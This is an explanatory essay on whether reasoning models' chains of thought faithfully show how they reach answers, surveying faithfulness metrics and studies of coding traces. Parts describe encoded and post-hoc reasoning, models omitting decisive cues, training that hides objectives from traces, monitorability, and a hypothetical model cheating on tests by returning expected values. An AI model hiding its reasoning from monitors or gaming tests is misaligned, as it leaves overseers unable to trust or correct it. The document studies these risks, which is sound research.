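# Chain of Thought and Expected Style: Does a Model's Visible Reasoning Show How It Reached Its Answer?

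## What a reasoning trace is

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before giving its final answer to a question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long traces. The text usually reads like a person thinking aloud, as the model restates the problem, tries to solve it, and often writes "wait" before correcting itself. People tend to take the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have spent several years testing whether that is true.

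Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. In its trace the model writes "I'll add a docstring for readability", and the function that follows has a docstring (a short description in plain English, placed just under the function's first line). The trace may report the real cause, if something inside the network registered that the code would be hard to read without a description and this led it to add one. But the network's training text also contained a vast number of published functions with docstrings, so it might have written one no matter what came before. In that case, it wrote "for readability" because people customarily write that after "I'll add a docstring". Both explanations fit the same text, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces it.

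### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then go through a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which is a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers attached to it, its hidden state. *Latent Debate* (2025), a paper on interpreting these states, gives the rule in one line, which in simplified notation is

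h(n, l) = f( h(1, l−1), …, h(n, l−1) )

The hidden state of token n at layer l depends on the hidden states of that token and all earlier tokens at layer l − 1. The last layer's output is converted into a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and its only visible output is this list of probabilities. After "I'll add a docstring for", the list presumably gives "readability" a high probability, "clarity" a somewhat lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. A program draws one token from the list, appends it to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. This loop produces both the trace and the answer, and the network has no separate machinery for either.

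By the rule above, information only moves up the stack. If the network works something out at layer 40, layers 41 and up can use the result at later tokens, but layers 1 to 40 can't. The only way around this in a standard transformer is to write the result down, because the program feeds each token it draws at the top back in at the bottom, which makes the result available to every layer.

Written steps can serve as working memory. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, includes a sample of displayed reasoning that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves zero, so the answer is 21. Each division needs the remainder from the one before, and once a remainder is written down, the model's next pass can start from it. *Reflection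 Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes written reasoning as a read-write memory, in which the model writes its state as text and reads it back to continue. Every token written requires extra computation.

Writing out intermediate steps provably expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) recounts proofs that standard transformers that must answer immediately cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a network of links are connected. If the number of intermediate steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, then transformers (with a slight generalisation of the standard design) can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve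 Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The same paper tested this on tasks such as iterated squaring, where no step can start until the previous one has finished. Models were far more accurate when they could write the steps out, especially models with few layers.

These results concern what written steps can do for a transformer. They don't establish that any particular sentence in a trace helps the model reach its answer, and some sentences appear not to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, includes a sample in which the question is the capital of France. The reasoning shown beside the answer calls this a well-known fact, then turns to the city's history and art and includes the remark that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The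 answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." It's hard to see what the model needed to work out here, and the passage reads as narration, a description of deliberation in the style people expect. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, compares such text to what a tutor might say while helping a student.

A single sentence in a reasoning trace can contain some words that affect the later output and others that don't. Suppose a model writes "I'll add a docstring for readability." The words "I'll add a docstring" become input to every later pass and very likely raise the chance that the model writes one. The words "for readability" may add nothing to that chance. A reader who sees the docstring will naturally believe the stated reason too, though it may not be why the model added the docstring.

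### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022, users had to ask a language model for a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that models answered simple logic and maths problems better when the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning. Simply asking the model to reason could also work. The best-known such request, "Let's think step by step", comes from a paper by researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* credits that paper with changing more than how people write prompts.

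Developers then used reinforcement learning to train the habit into models. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward (for example, by checking the final number or running the code), and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the score depends only on the final answer, training reinforces traces that lead to high-scoring answers, whether or not their wording describes how the network reached those answers.

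In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced the team it could scale up this kind of training. OpenAI released o1, the first of the new models, in 2024. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described reasoning models as having been "everywhere" since late 2024. They are now the norm, and developers can't turn off thinking on several of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

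### The raw trace, the summary and the later explanation

Readers meet three different texts under the name of "the model's reasoning", and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

The raw trace is the sequence of tokens that the model generated before its answer. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its scratch work there as ordinary text, then emits another marker that opens the "final" channel. Software sorts the two into separate streams. Models keep scratch work out of the final channel only by learned convention, and they can fail to follow it. Ronacher reports that older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a location where the computer discards text.

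Commercial products display a summary of the reasoning. In Anthropic's case, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but outsiders have no raw text to compare it with. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but doesn't see. The division steps and the musings about Paris quoted above are also summaries. So a phrase like "for readability" in a commercial product's reasoning display may come from the summariser.

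An explanation given after the answer differs from a reasoning trace. If the programmer now asks "Why did you add a docstring?", the model writes new text using new forward passes, and it may no longer have its old trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that in a conversation of several steps the system discards the reasoning tokens after each turn. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly tells developers to drop the earlier analysis text from later turns once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still in the middle of using tools. Without the trace, the model has to work from the request and the finished code, which is roughly what an outside reader would have. By contrast, developers using Anthropic's models send back an encrypted copy of the trace, from which the server can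 reconstruct the original thinking for the next prompt. Even then, the explanation is new text, with the old trace as one of its inputs.

People in the industry also fail to distinguish these texts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, "We have released the chain of thought," but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

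Anyone can ask any model to explain its answer afterwards, but access to the raw trace and the summary depends on the developer. Access in 2026 is as follows.

| Models | Raw trace | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Withheld | Only if the developer requests it |
| Anthropic's Claude | Withheld at every setting | Available, but off by default on current models |
| Google's Gemini | Withheld | Available |
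| Open-weight models (gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking and others) | Open to anyone who runs the model | Not needed |

The Gemini row draws on Quanta Magazine and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Developers of open-weight models publish the network's parameters, so anyone who runs such a model can see every token it produces.

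Users used to be able to see more of the raw reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Google also withdrew the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes users who called this change a "massive regression" because they had relied on the text to find out where an answer went wrong. OpenAI says it shows only summaries for safety reasons, and Anthropic says it does so to prevent misuse.

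This also limits research, because outsiders who want to study raw traces have to use open-weight or old models. Even OpenAI, in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking as outside comparisons because their full reasoning text is available. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not always apply to the newest commercial ones.

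### The text and the computation

When OpenAI introduced its hidden chain of thought in September 2024, it wrote that the text would let the company "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Faithful here means that the text correctly reports what drove the answer. It is easy to overlook that assumption, partly because "reasoning" can mean either the trace or the internal computation, the numerical operations inside the network that determine each token, including those in the trace. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this sort of naming in 1976, arguing that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown.

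The research literature has the same ambiguity. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines a model's reasoning as a series of intermediate steps, each of which may be a piece of text or a hidden state. It calls the reasoning explicit if the steps are written out as text and implicit if they stay inside the model. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes between the written words, the path of hidden states, and the amount of step-by-step computation. The amount of computation matters because a longer trace always requires more forward passes. If a model does better when it writes a trace, the content of the words may have helped, or only the extra passes.

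In this position paper, Wang argues that the hidden states should be the default object of study, but concedes that most existing experiments change all three things at once. Wang also allows for exceptions, such as systems in which a separate program executes the written steps, so the answer has to depend on them.

A model's design partly determines how much of its computation passes through text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so results from later layers can return to earlier ones without being written out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats this as an alternative way to add sequential steps, without requiring them to be in language. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI uses the technique, also called recurrent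 depth, in part of its Astra model. Some of what the model does between question and answer therefore never appears in words. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

Even without loops, the words and the computation are different things. In the docstring example, the text is six words long. The computation is whatever made those words probable and then made the docstring probable, and the words and the docstring may have had different causes.

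## Faithful, plausible and legible: three properties of a trace

Researchers call a trace legible if a reader can understand its sentences, plausible if a reader finds it convincing as an account of the answer, and faithful if it correctly reports what drove the answer. For example, a programmer who reads "I'll add a docstring for readability" can easily understand and believe the sentence, but it may still be wrong about why the docstring is there. People can judge whether a trace is legible or plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the network.

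Jacovi and Goldberg made this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), before reasoning models existed. If people understood a model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program because they'd trust the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided.

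A reasoning trace can have any one of the three properties without the others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", and gets the correct answer, 30 cm. The trace is legible, but it's false as an account of how the model got the answer, because following the written steps would give 33 cm. The 13 came from some computation that isn't in the text.

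A faithful trace can also be hard to read. Suppose a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by the divisions described earlier, and uses each written remainder in the next step, but writes everything in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Few people could follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Under its rules, a trace in a language the user can't read may get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. When an AI model graded correct answers to hard questions, five models from 2025 scored at least 97% on legibility and 95% on coverage. A trace may contain a good route to the answer that isn't the one the model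 took, so these scores don't measure faithfulness, as the paper acknowledges.

Some plausible traces leave out the deciding cue. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases to diagnose. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without a trace, and the model almost never mentioned it. Sex may be good evidence for a diagnosis, but a doctor reading the symptoms and laboratory values in such a trace would presumably find it convincing without learning that sex had played a part.

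### The path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a formal account. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer reaches it through the trace, along the path P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the trace. From this picture they derive three requirements:

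- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so someone who knows the trace should have little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so once you know the trace, the prompt should tell you almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. If somebody altered the trace, the answer would change.

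Take a toy question: "What is 17 × 6? A colleague thinks it's N." In half the prompts N is 102, which is right, and in the other half it's 112. Here are five ways a model might behave.

| What the model does | H(A \| C) | I(P; A \| C) | Does editing the trace change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies in the trace, gets 102, then answers N anyway | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Multiplies in the trace, gets 102, then answers with the average of 102 and N | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
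| Multiplies in the trace, then picks 102 or 112 at random | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Writes "the colleague says N, so N" and copies N from the trace | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Writes "the colleague says N, so N" and copies N from the prompt | 0 | 0 | No |

The model that multiplies and then answers N fails all three requirements. Its trace is always the same, so someone who reads only the trace has to guess between 102 and 112 at even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. Reading the prompt as well would remove that bit. The averaging model does use its trace, but the colleague's number still affects its answer without passing through the trace. The random model satisfies completeness trivially, since nothing in the prompt affects its answer.

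The two copying models write exactly the same words, so nobody can tell them apart by reading their traces. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the number in each trace to 113 and checking how each model answers.

Sufficiency and completeness, as Jia and colleagues define them, aren't quite logically independent, although the paper says all three properties are. A fully sufficient trace is automatically complete, because I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) by a standard identity and entropy can't be negative. The measurements can still disagree, because Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with an outside model that reads the trace. Given "60 + 42 = 102", that model will assign nearly all its probability to 102, so the measured entropy will be low even if the original model answered 112.

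For the other two requirements, they stop the answer from drawing directly on either the prompt or the trace and measure how far the answer's probabilities shift. They also compute gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text. To check the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint far more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocking the trace gave the opposite ranking. This is weak validation, because it covers only two models and tests faithfulness only by whether a model mentioned the hint.

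### Testing a reason without knowing the process

The model that writes "the colleague says 112, so 112" copies the number from the prompt. It fails the necessity test even though what it wrote is true, because the colleague's remark is why it answered 112.

The writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, uses cases like this to make a general objection. Nobody knows how a model really reached its answer, so nobody can check directly whether a trace reflects it. Researchers instead test whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace, which is easier. But an accurate trace can fail that test if the same internal reasoning produced both the trace and the answer. An inaccurate trace can also pass, for example if a model wrote an argument that the answer is A because of B, while the wording carried a hidden message that the answer is A because of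 C.

Nostalgebraist also objects to experiments in which researchers corrupt a trace and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then gives you back control just before you name the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the experimenter records that your answer didn't follow from your reasoning. A model that knows the answer to an easy question is in the same position when its trace is corrupted. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had already argued that the existing tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still treats faithfulness as an open validation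 problem because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions.

I think one can grant most of this and still test stated reasons.

We can show that a trace is unfaithful without knowing how the model reached its answer. If changing the colleague's number from 102 to 112 changes the model's answer, then the multiplication in the trace isn't the whole reason for that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are much better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, since one good counterexample is enough to disprove it.

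Such counterfactual tests can even put a number on a missing influence. This is how Bürger and colleagues arrived at their figure for patient sex. They ran the same case many times with an attribute in the prompt and many times without it, and computed

(p_with − p_without) / p_with

where each p is the share of runs that end in the target answer. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without it, then the attribute made the difference in at least a fifth of the right diagnoses it gave with the attribute present. The calculation assumes that adding the attribute doesn't make the model more likely to get there by other routes. It also can't tell you which fifth, so it says something about a large batch of traces and nothing certain about any one of them.

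When a test removes a possible cause of a model's output, an unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. Networks often have several routes to the same result, so the model may have used another one. The same limit applies to the docstring. A programmer could request the Fahrenheit function a few hundred times and add to half the requests that nobody will ever read the code. If docstrings appeared equally often in both halves, that would count against "for readability" as the cause, but readability could still be one of several causes.

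So nostalgebraist is right that a trace may pass every test and still be unfaithful. Faced with the same difficulty, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. Their reason is that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails.

### How traces go wrong

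The mildest failure is omission. Every statement in the diagnosis trace might be accurate, but the trace leaves out the patient's sex. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers are too quick to call this unfaithfulness. A network performs many computations at once, so any account in sentences has to leave most of them out.

They also show that a hint can influence a model's answer by shaping its reasoning, even when the trace never mentions the hint. They took traces that models had written with a hint in the prompt, kept those that never mentioned the hint, and placed them after the original question, without the hint. In three small models, a trace written under the hint that "a Stanford professor" favoured some answer made that answer more probable, even though neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned the professor.

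This dispute is partly about how to define faithfulness. Jia and colleagues make completeness a condition of it, while Zaman and Srivastava treat the two as separate. Under either definition, a reader who never learns which cue decided the answer misunderstands why the model gave it.

A trace can have worse faults than omission. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes three "pathologies". In post-hoc rationalisation, the model already has its answer and writes a justification for it. In internalised reasoning, the model reasons inside the network, using the forward passes it gets from writing the trace, and the words themselves are irrelevant. In encoded reasoning, the model uses the words to reason, but as a private code rather than with their ordinary meaning.

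To detect these, Liu and colleagues alter the trace and see how the probability of the model's original answer changes. For their Necessity metric they remove the trace. For Paraphrasability they reword it, and for Substantivity they replace it with an equally long trace about an unrelated problem. If p₀ is the answer's probability after the original trace and p₁ its probability with no trace, then

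Necessity = (log p₀ − log p₁) / −(log p₀ + log p₁)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives about 0.91, and no change gives 0. The other two metrics have the same form, except that Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so that it goes negative when rewording does harm. Each condition should leave its own pattern:

| Kind of trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
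| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

Liu and colleagues tried this on versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think that they had trained to show each pathology, on puzzles such as finding the largest island in a grid. Each metric detected the pathology it was designed for, although the signal for encoded reasoning sometimes faded as training continued. The post-hoc case was easy because the prompt still contained the correct answer when they removed the trace. They had more trouble training models to encode or internalise their reasoning without losing accuracy. It is still unclear how well the metrics work on models that develop these pathologies without being trained to show them.

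None of the three metrics tests for omissions. A trace will count as healthy if it contributes to the answer, still works when reworded and is about the right problem, even if the model has left out the fact that decided the answer.

### What an observer needs

Many people read a trace to find out whether the model is about to do something bad, not to get a full explanation. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace or actions. Bürger and colleagues, who take their definition from researchers at OpenAI, distinguish three kinds of question: what influenced an answer, what steps the model took, and what properties the output has, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

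An unfaithful trace can be good enough for such a question. Suppose a model can't fix a bug and writes "I'll just return the values the tests expect", then does so, and adds a docstring "for readability". The observer has caught the cheating, even if the reason for the docstring is invented or the model left out half of what led it to cheat. Barez and colleagues also accept this use of traces, since a monitor benefits whenever some sign of bad intent appears in the text.

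Traces still had omissions when Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a trace. In those cases the trace can't be a justification for an answer the model already had. The study tested an idea that gave many researchers hope: hard problems would make traces trustworthy, because a model that can't solve a problem without a trace has to work it out in writing. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult benchmarks for this reason.

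Their explanation is that a model may need its trace for one part of a problem and not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then account for the patient's age in a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. They expect traces to become reliable about a property when handling that property itself takes many consecutive passes. Planning an elaborate deception might take that many, but a slight bias probably doesn't. They haven't tested this yet.

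### The case against calling a trace an explanation

Barez and colleagues make the best-known case against treating a trace as an explanation. They want an explanation to meet four conditions. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning given. The account must include every critical cause, though not every operation in the network. And the reasoning must be sound. They say soundness is not strictly required, but then include it among conditions that are jointly necessary. It's hard to see why it should be required, since if a model reached its answer through a mistake, a faithful trace would include that mistake.

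Their main argument is that traces regularly break these conditions, and that the design of transformers makes this likely to continue. A network runs several computations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences, so it can follow at most one of them. They consider some failures worse than others. A trace that justifies an answer the model took from a hint is "actively misleading". When a model corrects an error without mentioning it, as with the triangle, the answer is still good despite the flawed written reasoning. A trace that omits a shortcut is incomplete but not false, and can be useful if someone checks it by other means.

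To find out how many researchers ignore the problem, they also collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort excerpts by how much each paper relies on traces as explanations. In 217 papers, the method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Of these, 186 relied on traces in their methods, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 for safety or oversight. Another 152 showed traces to people as explanations without basing a method or safety argument on them. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 papers out of 35.

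These figures depend a good deal on how the papers are counted. In the paper's first version, from July 2025, Barez and colleagues used looser categories and got 244 papers. When they classified 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83. Their figure for autonomous vehicles was 17 out of 27 papers, while the new version has 14 out of 37 for autonomous robots. The overall result, between a fifth and a quarter, changed less between versions than the figures for particular fields.

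One might reply that people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made in other ways, and nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect more of a language model. Barez and colleagues answer that in fields like medicine and law we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while researchers often take traces at face value. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its trace. They also note that we can examine a model's activations, but have no right to open up a person's head.

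## Coding conventions: a case where the model writes what is expected

A coding convention is a customary way of writing code that usually leaves what the program does unchanged. The programmer who asked for a temperature converter might get this Python function back:

```python
def fahrenheit_to_celsius(temp_f: float) -> float:
    """Convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius."""
    # Remove the 32-degree offset, then rescale
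    return (temp_f - 32) * 5 / 9
```

The text in triple quotes is the docstring. The line starting with `#` is a comment, a note for human readers that Python skips. The two mentions of `float` are type hints, which show that the function takes and returns a decimal number, though Python doesn't enforce them. If you delete the docstring, comment and type hints, the function still turns 212 into 100.

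A converter works equally well with or without a docstring, so something other than the task itself must have led the model to include one. In a long calculation, by contrast, a wrong intermediate number often leads to a wrong answer, so training on correct answers puts some pressure on what the model writes.

Suppose the trace again contains the sentence "I'll add a docstring for readability." Readers can see the convention in the code and the stated reason in the trace, but neither text shows what caused the model to add the docstring. It's easy to mistake the reason for the cause because the reason is a good one, since docstrings do make code easier to read. But it would be a good reason for anyone to add a docstring, and this model may have added one for a different reason.

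### Three senses of "expected"

One might say that the model added the docstring because it was expected, but that could mean at least three things.

It could mean that docstrings, and the customary reason for them, are common in the training text. For example, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to document every function, class and major block of some existing code, without changing its logic, to improve "readability, maintainability, and clarity". Some of the code that newer models learn from may also come from older models. *code_transformed* (2025) found that code on GitHub has become more like model-written code since early 2023, for instance by becoming easier to maintain. You'd expect that trend if models had caused the change, but it doesn't prove that they did.

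"Expected" could also mean that graders rewarded docstrings during training. These graders may be people or other models. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model graders on programs that did the same thing but differed on the surface, for example in their variable names or comments, and found that these differences shifted the verdicts. One grader correctly called a program wrong, then called it correct after the researchers added a superficial appeal to authority. Larger graders weren't reliably better. A model in training could earn higher scores from such a grader by writing more comments, whether or not anyone needed them.

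Or the model may have inferred from the request that a person would have to understand the function later, and adapted the code to that reader. Models can drop a convention when instructed to. *MultiAIGCD* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting AI-written code, instructed models to leave out comments, and most of the resulting programs had none. But following an explicit instruction is easier than judging what a reader needs. A model could leave out comments whenever it is told to and still put docstrings on everything otherwise.

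The docstring in the converter could have exactly the same wording under all three accounts. The explanation "for readability" is faithful in the ordinary sense only under the last one. If the model was following its training text, the programmers who wrote that text used docstrings for readability, and the model picked up their explanation along with their habit. If graders rewarded docstrings, they may have done so because docstrings make code easier to read. Readability is part of the docstring's history under every account, which helps make the explanation so plausible. The three causes could also have acted together.

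### What models write about style

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the most detailed look at what models write while coding. They gave 230 Python tasks from real software projects to five open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-7B, three sizes of Qwen3, and QwQ-32B), which produced 1,150 traces. Two experienced programmers read 725 of the traces, briefly described each passage, and merged the descriptions into a list of "reasoning actions". They used the remaining 425 traces to check that they could apply the list independently, and agreed substantially (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The final list has 15 actions in four phases.

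| Phase | Reasoning actions |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements gathering | Task identification, context understanding, constraint identification |
| Solution planning | Knowledge recall, control flow construction, solution comparison, ambiguity recognition |
| Implementation generation | Scaffold (partial) code generation, complete code generation |
| Reflection | Unit test creation, post-hoc alternative exploration, edge case identification, flaw identification, style check, self-assertion |

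A style check is a passage where the model considers whether its code follows coding conventions, formatting standards and good documentation practice. The annotators added this category only in the checking round, when they found traces that the first 14 actions didn't cover. Style checks appear in fewer than half of all traces. The paper's example, from DeepSeek-R1-7B, is "I'll make sure the code is properly indented and follows Python syntax."

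This style check is odd because the model writes that it will indent its code correctly later, which isn't optional, since Python won't run code with broken indentation. One of the most common combinations of actions in DeepSeek-R1-7B's traces includes a style check but no partial or complete code, so those traces had nothing to check yet.

Other passages are even more clearly in the style of a human programmer. Qwen3-1.7B wrote that its code might have problems but "it's the best I can do under time constraints", although the prompt had set no deadline. Qwen3-14B tested its function by multiplying 1.5 by 1024³ and wrote "Correct" after getting 1,990,659,072, although the right answer is 1,610,612,736.

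A count like this can show that models write about style, roughly how often, and that some do it more than others, but not why the code has the conventions it has. Halim and colleagues write that models perform style checks "when readability or conventions are at stake", but that's a claim about causes, and they observed only that the passages occur. They also included a docstring for each function in the prompt and asked for nothing but code, so the study wasn't set up to find out when models add docstrings unprompted. Some traces contained documentation-like text that was missing from the final code. More than half of the traces have no style check, though the models presumably indented their code in nearly all of them, so they evidently don't need to write about a convention to follow it.

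Correlations don't help much either. Of the 15 actions, writing unit tests had the strongest link with correct code, but the link was still weak. It could come from task difficulty, because models wrote tests in 40% of traces for self-contained tasks, which were far easier, and in under 11% for tasks that relied on other parts of a project. When the researchers prompted models to write tests first, success rates rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, which they accept could be chance. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, sorted 3,376 coding traces with a similar list of eight actions, and they treat the patterns as "observable regularities" rather than direct evidence of what goes on inside the model.

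### How much of a trace the code needs

Learning whether a passage matters requires removing it and seeing what happens. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) did this on 866 Python tasks. In 538 of them, 164 from the HumanEval Pro benchmark and 374 from MBPP Pro, the model had to write a function and then a harder one that calls it. The other 328 were real bugs from open-source projects.

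Their opening example is a request for a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. Qwen3-32B wrote a trace of 7,430 tokens, then a correct solution of 12 lines and 103 tokens. Here is how the trace breaks down:

| What the model was doing | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Revising code | 2,923 |
| Drafting code | 1,541 |
| Choosing a method | 1,496 |
| Understanding the task | 1,175 |
| Checking the solution | 211 |
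| Writing out the solution | 84 |

The complete function was already in the trace before the last 211 tokens of checking.

Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned on and off. Over five runs, reasoning raised its average score from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro and from 3.5% to 7.9% on the bugs. On MBPP Pro, the model typically wrote over 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task, but its average score rose only from 68.1% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the four reasoning models in the study, longer traces didn't reliably go with better results.

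Four of the researchers also labelled passages by hand. In code generation, 43% of passages were about choosing an approach, 34% about checking a solution and 17% about understanding the request. In bug fixing, 46% were about finding the fault. None of their six categories was for style, and they found no recurring kind of passage that needed a seventh. They warn that a passage labelled "verification" contains text that checks a solution, but this doesn't show that the model checked anything internally.

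They then cut short 3,464 stored traces, one per task from each of the four reasoning models. They gave Qwen3-32B the original request and the shortened trace, and had it write the code with its reasoning switched off. Having a new model write the answer can itself change the score, so they compared these answers with ones Qwen3-32B wrote from the full traces. Keeping only the first half or the first quarter of each trace led to no statistically significant drop in score for any model on any benchmark.

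This result is easy to overread. In the eight comparisons on code generation, the score fell in seven when half the trace was gone, by 1.4 points on average over all eight. HumanEval Pro has only 164 tasks, so a drop of two or three points means four or five tasks, which is hard to tell from noise. It also helps to put the scores for shortened traces next to the scores with no trace at all. For Qwen3-32B they are as follows (the no-trace figures come from the separate comparison over five runs):

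| Part of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| First 25% | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| First 50% | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| First 75% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% |

On HumanEval Pro, the full trace raised the score by 5.7 points and the first half alone raised it by about 3.1, so the second half may well have contributed nearly half the benefit. On MBPP Pro, even the full trace brought hardly any benefit.

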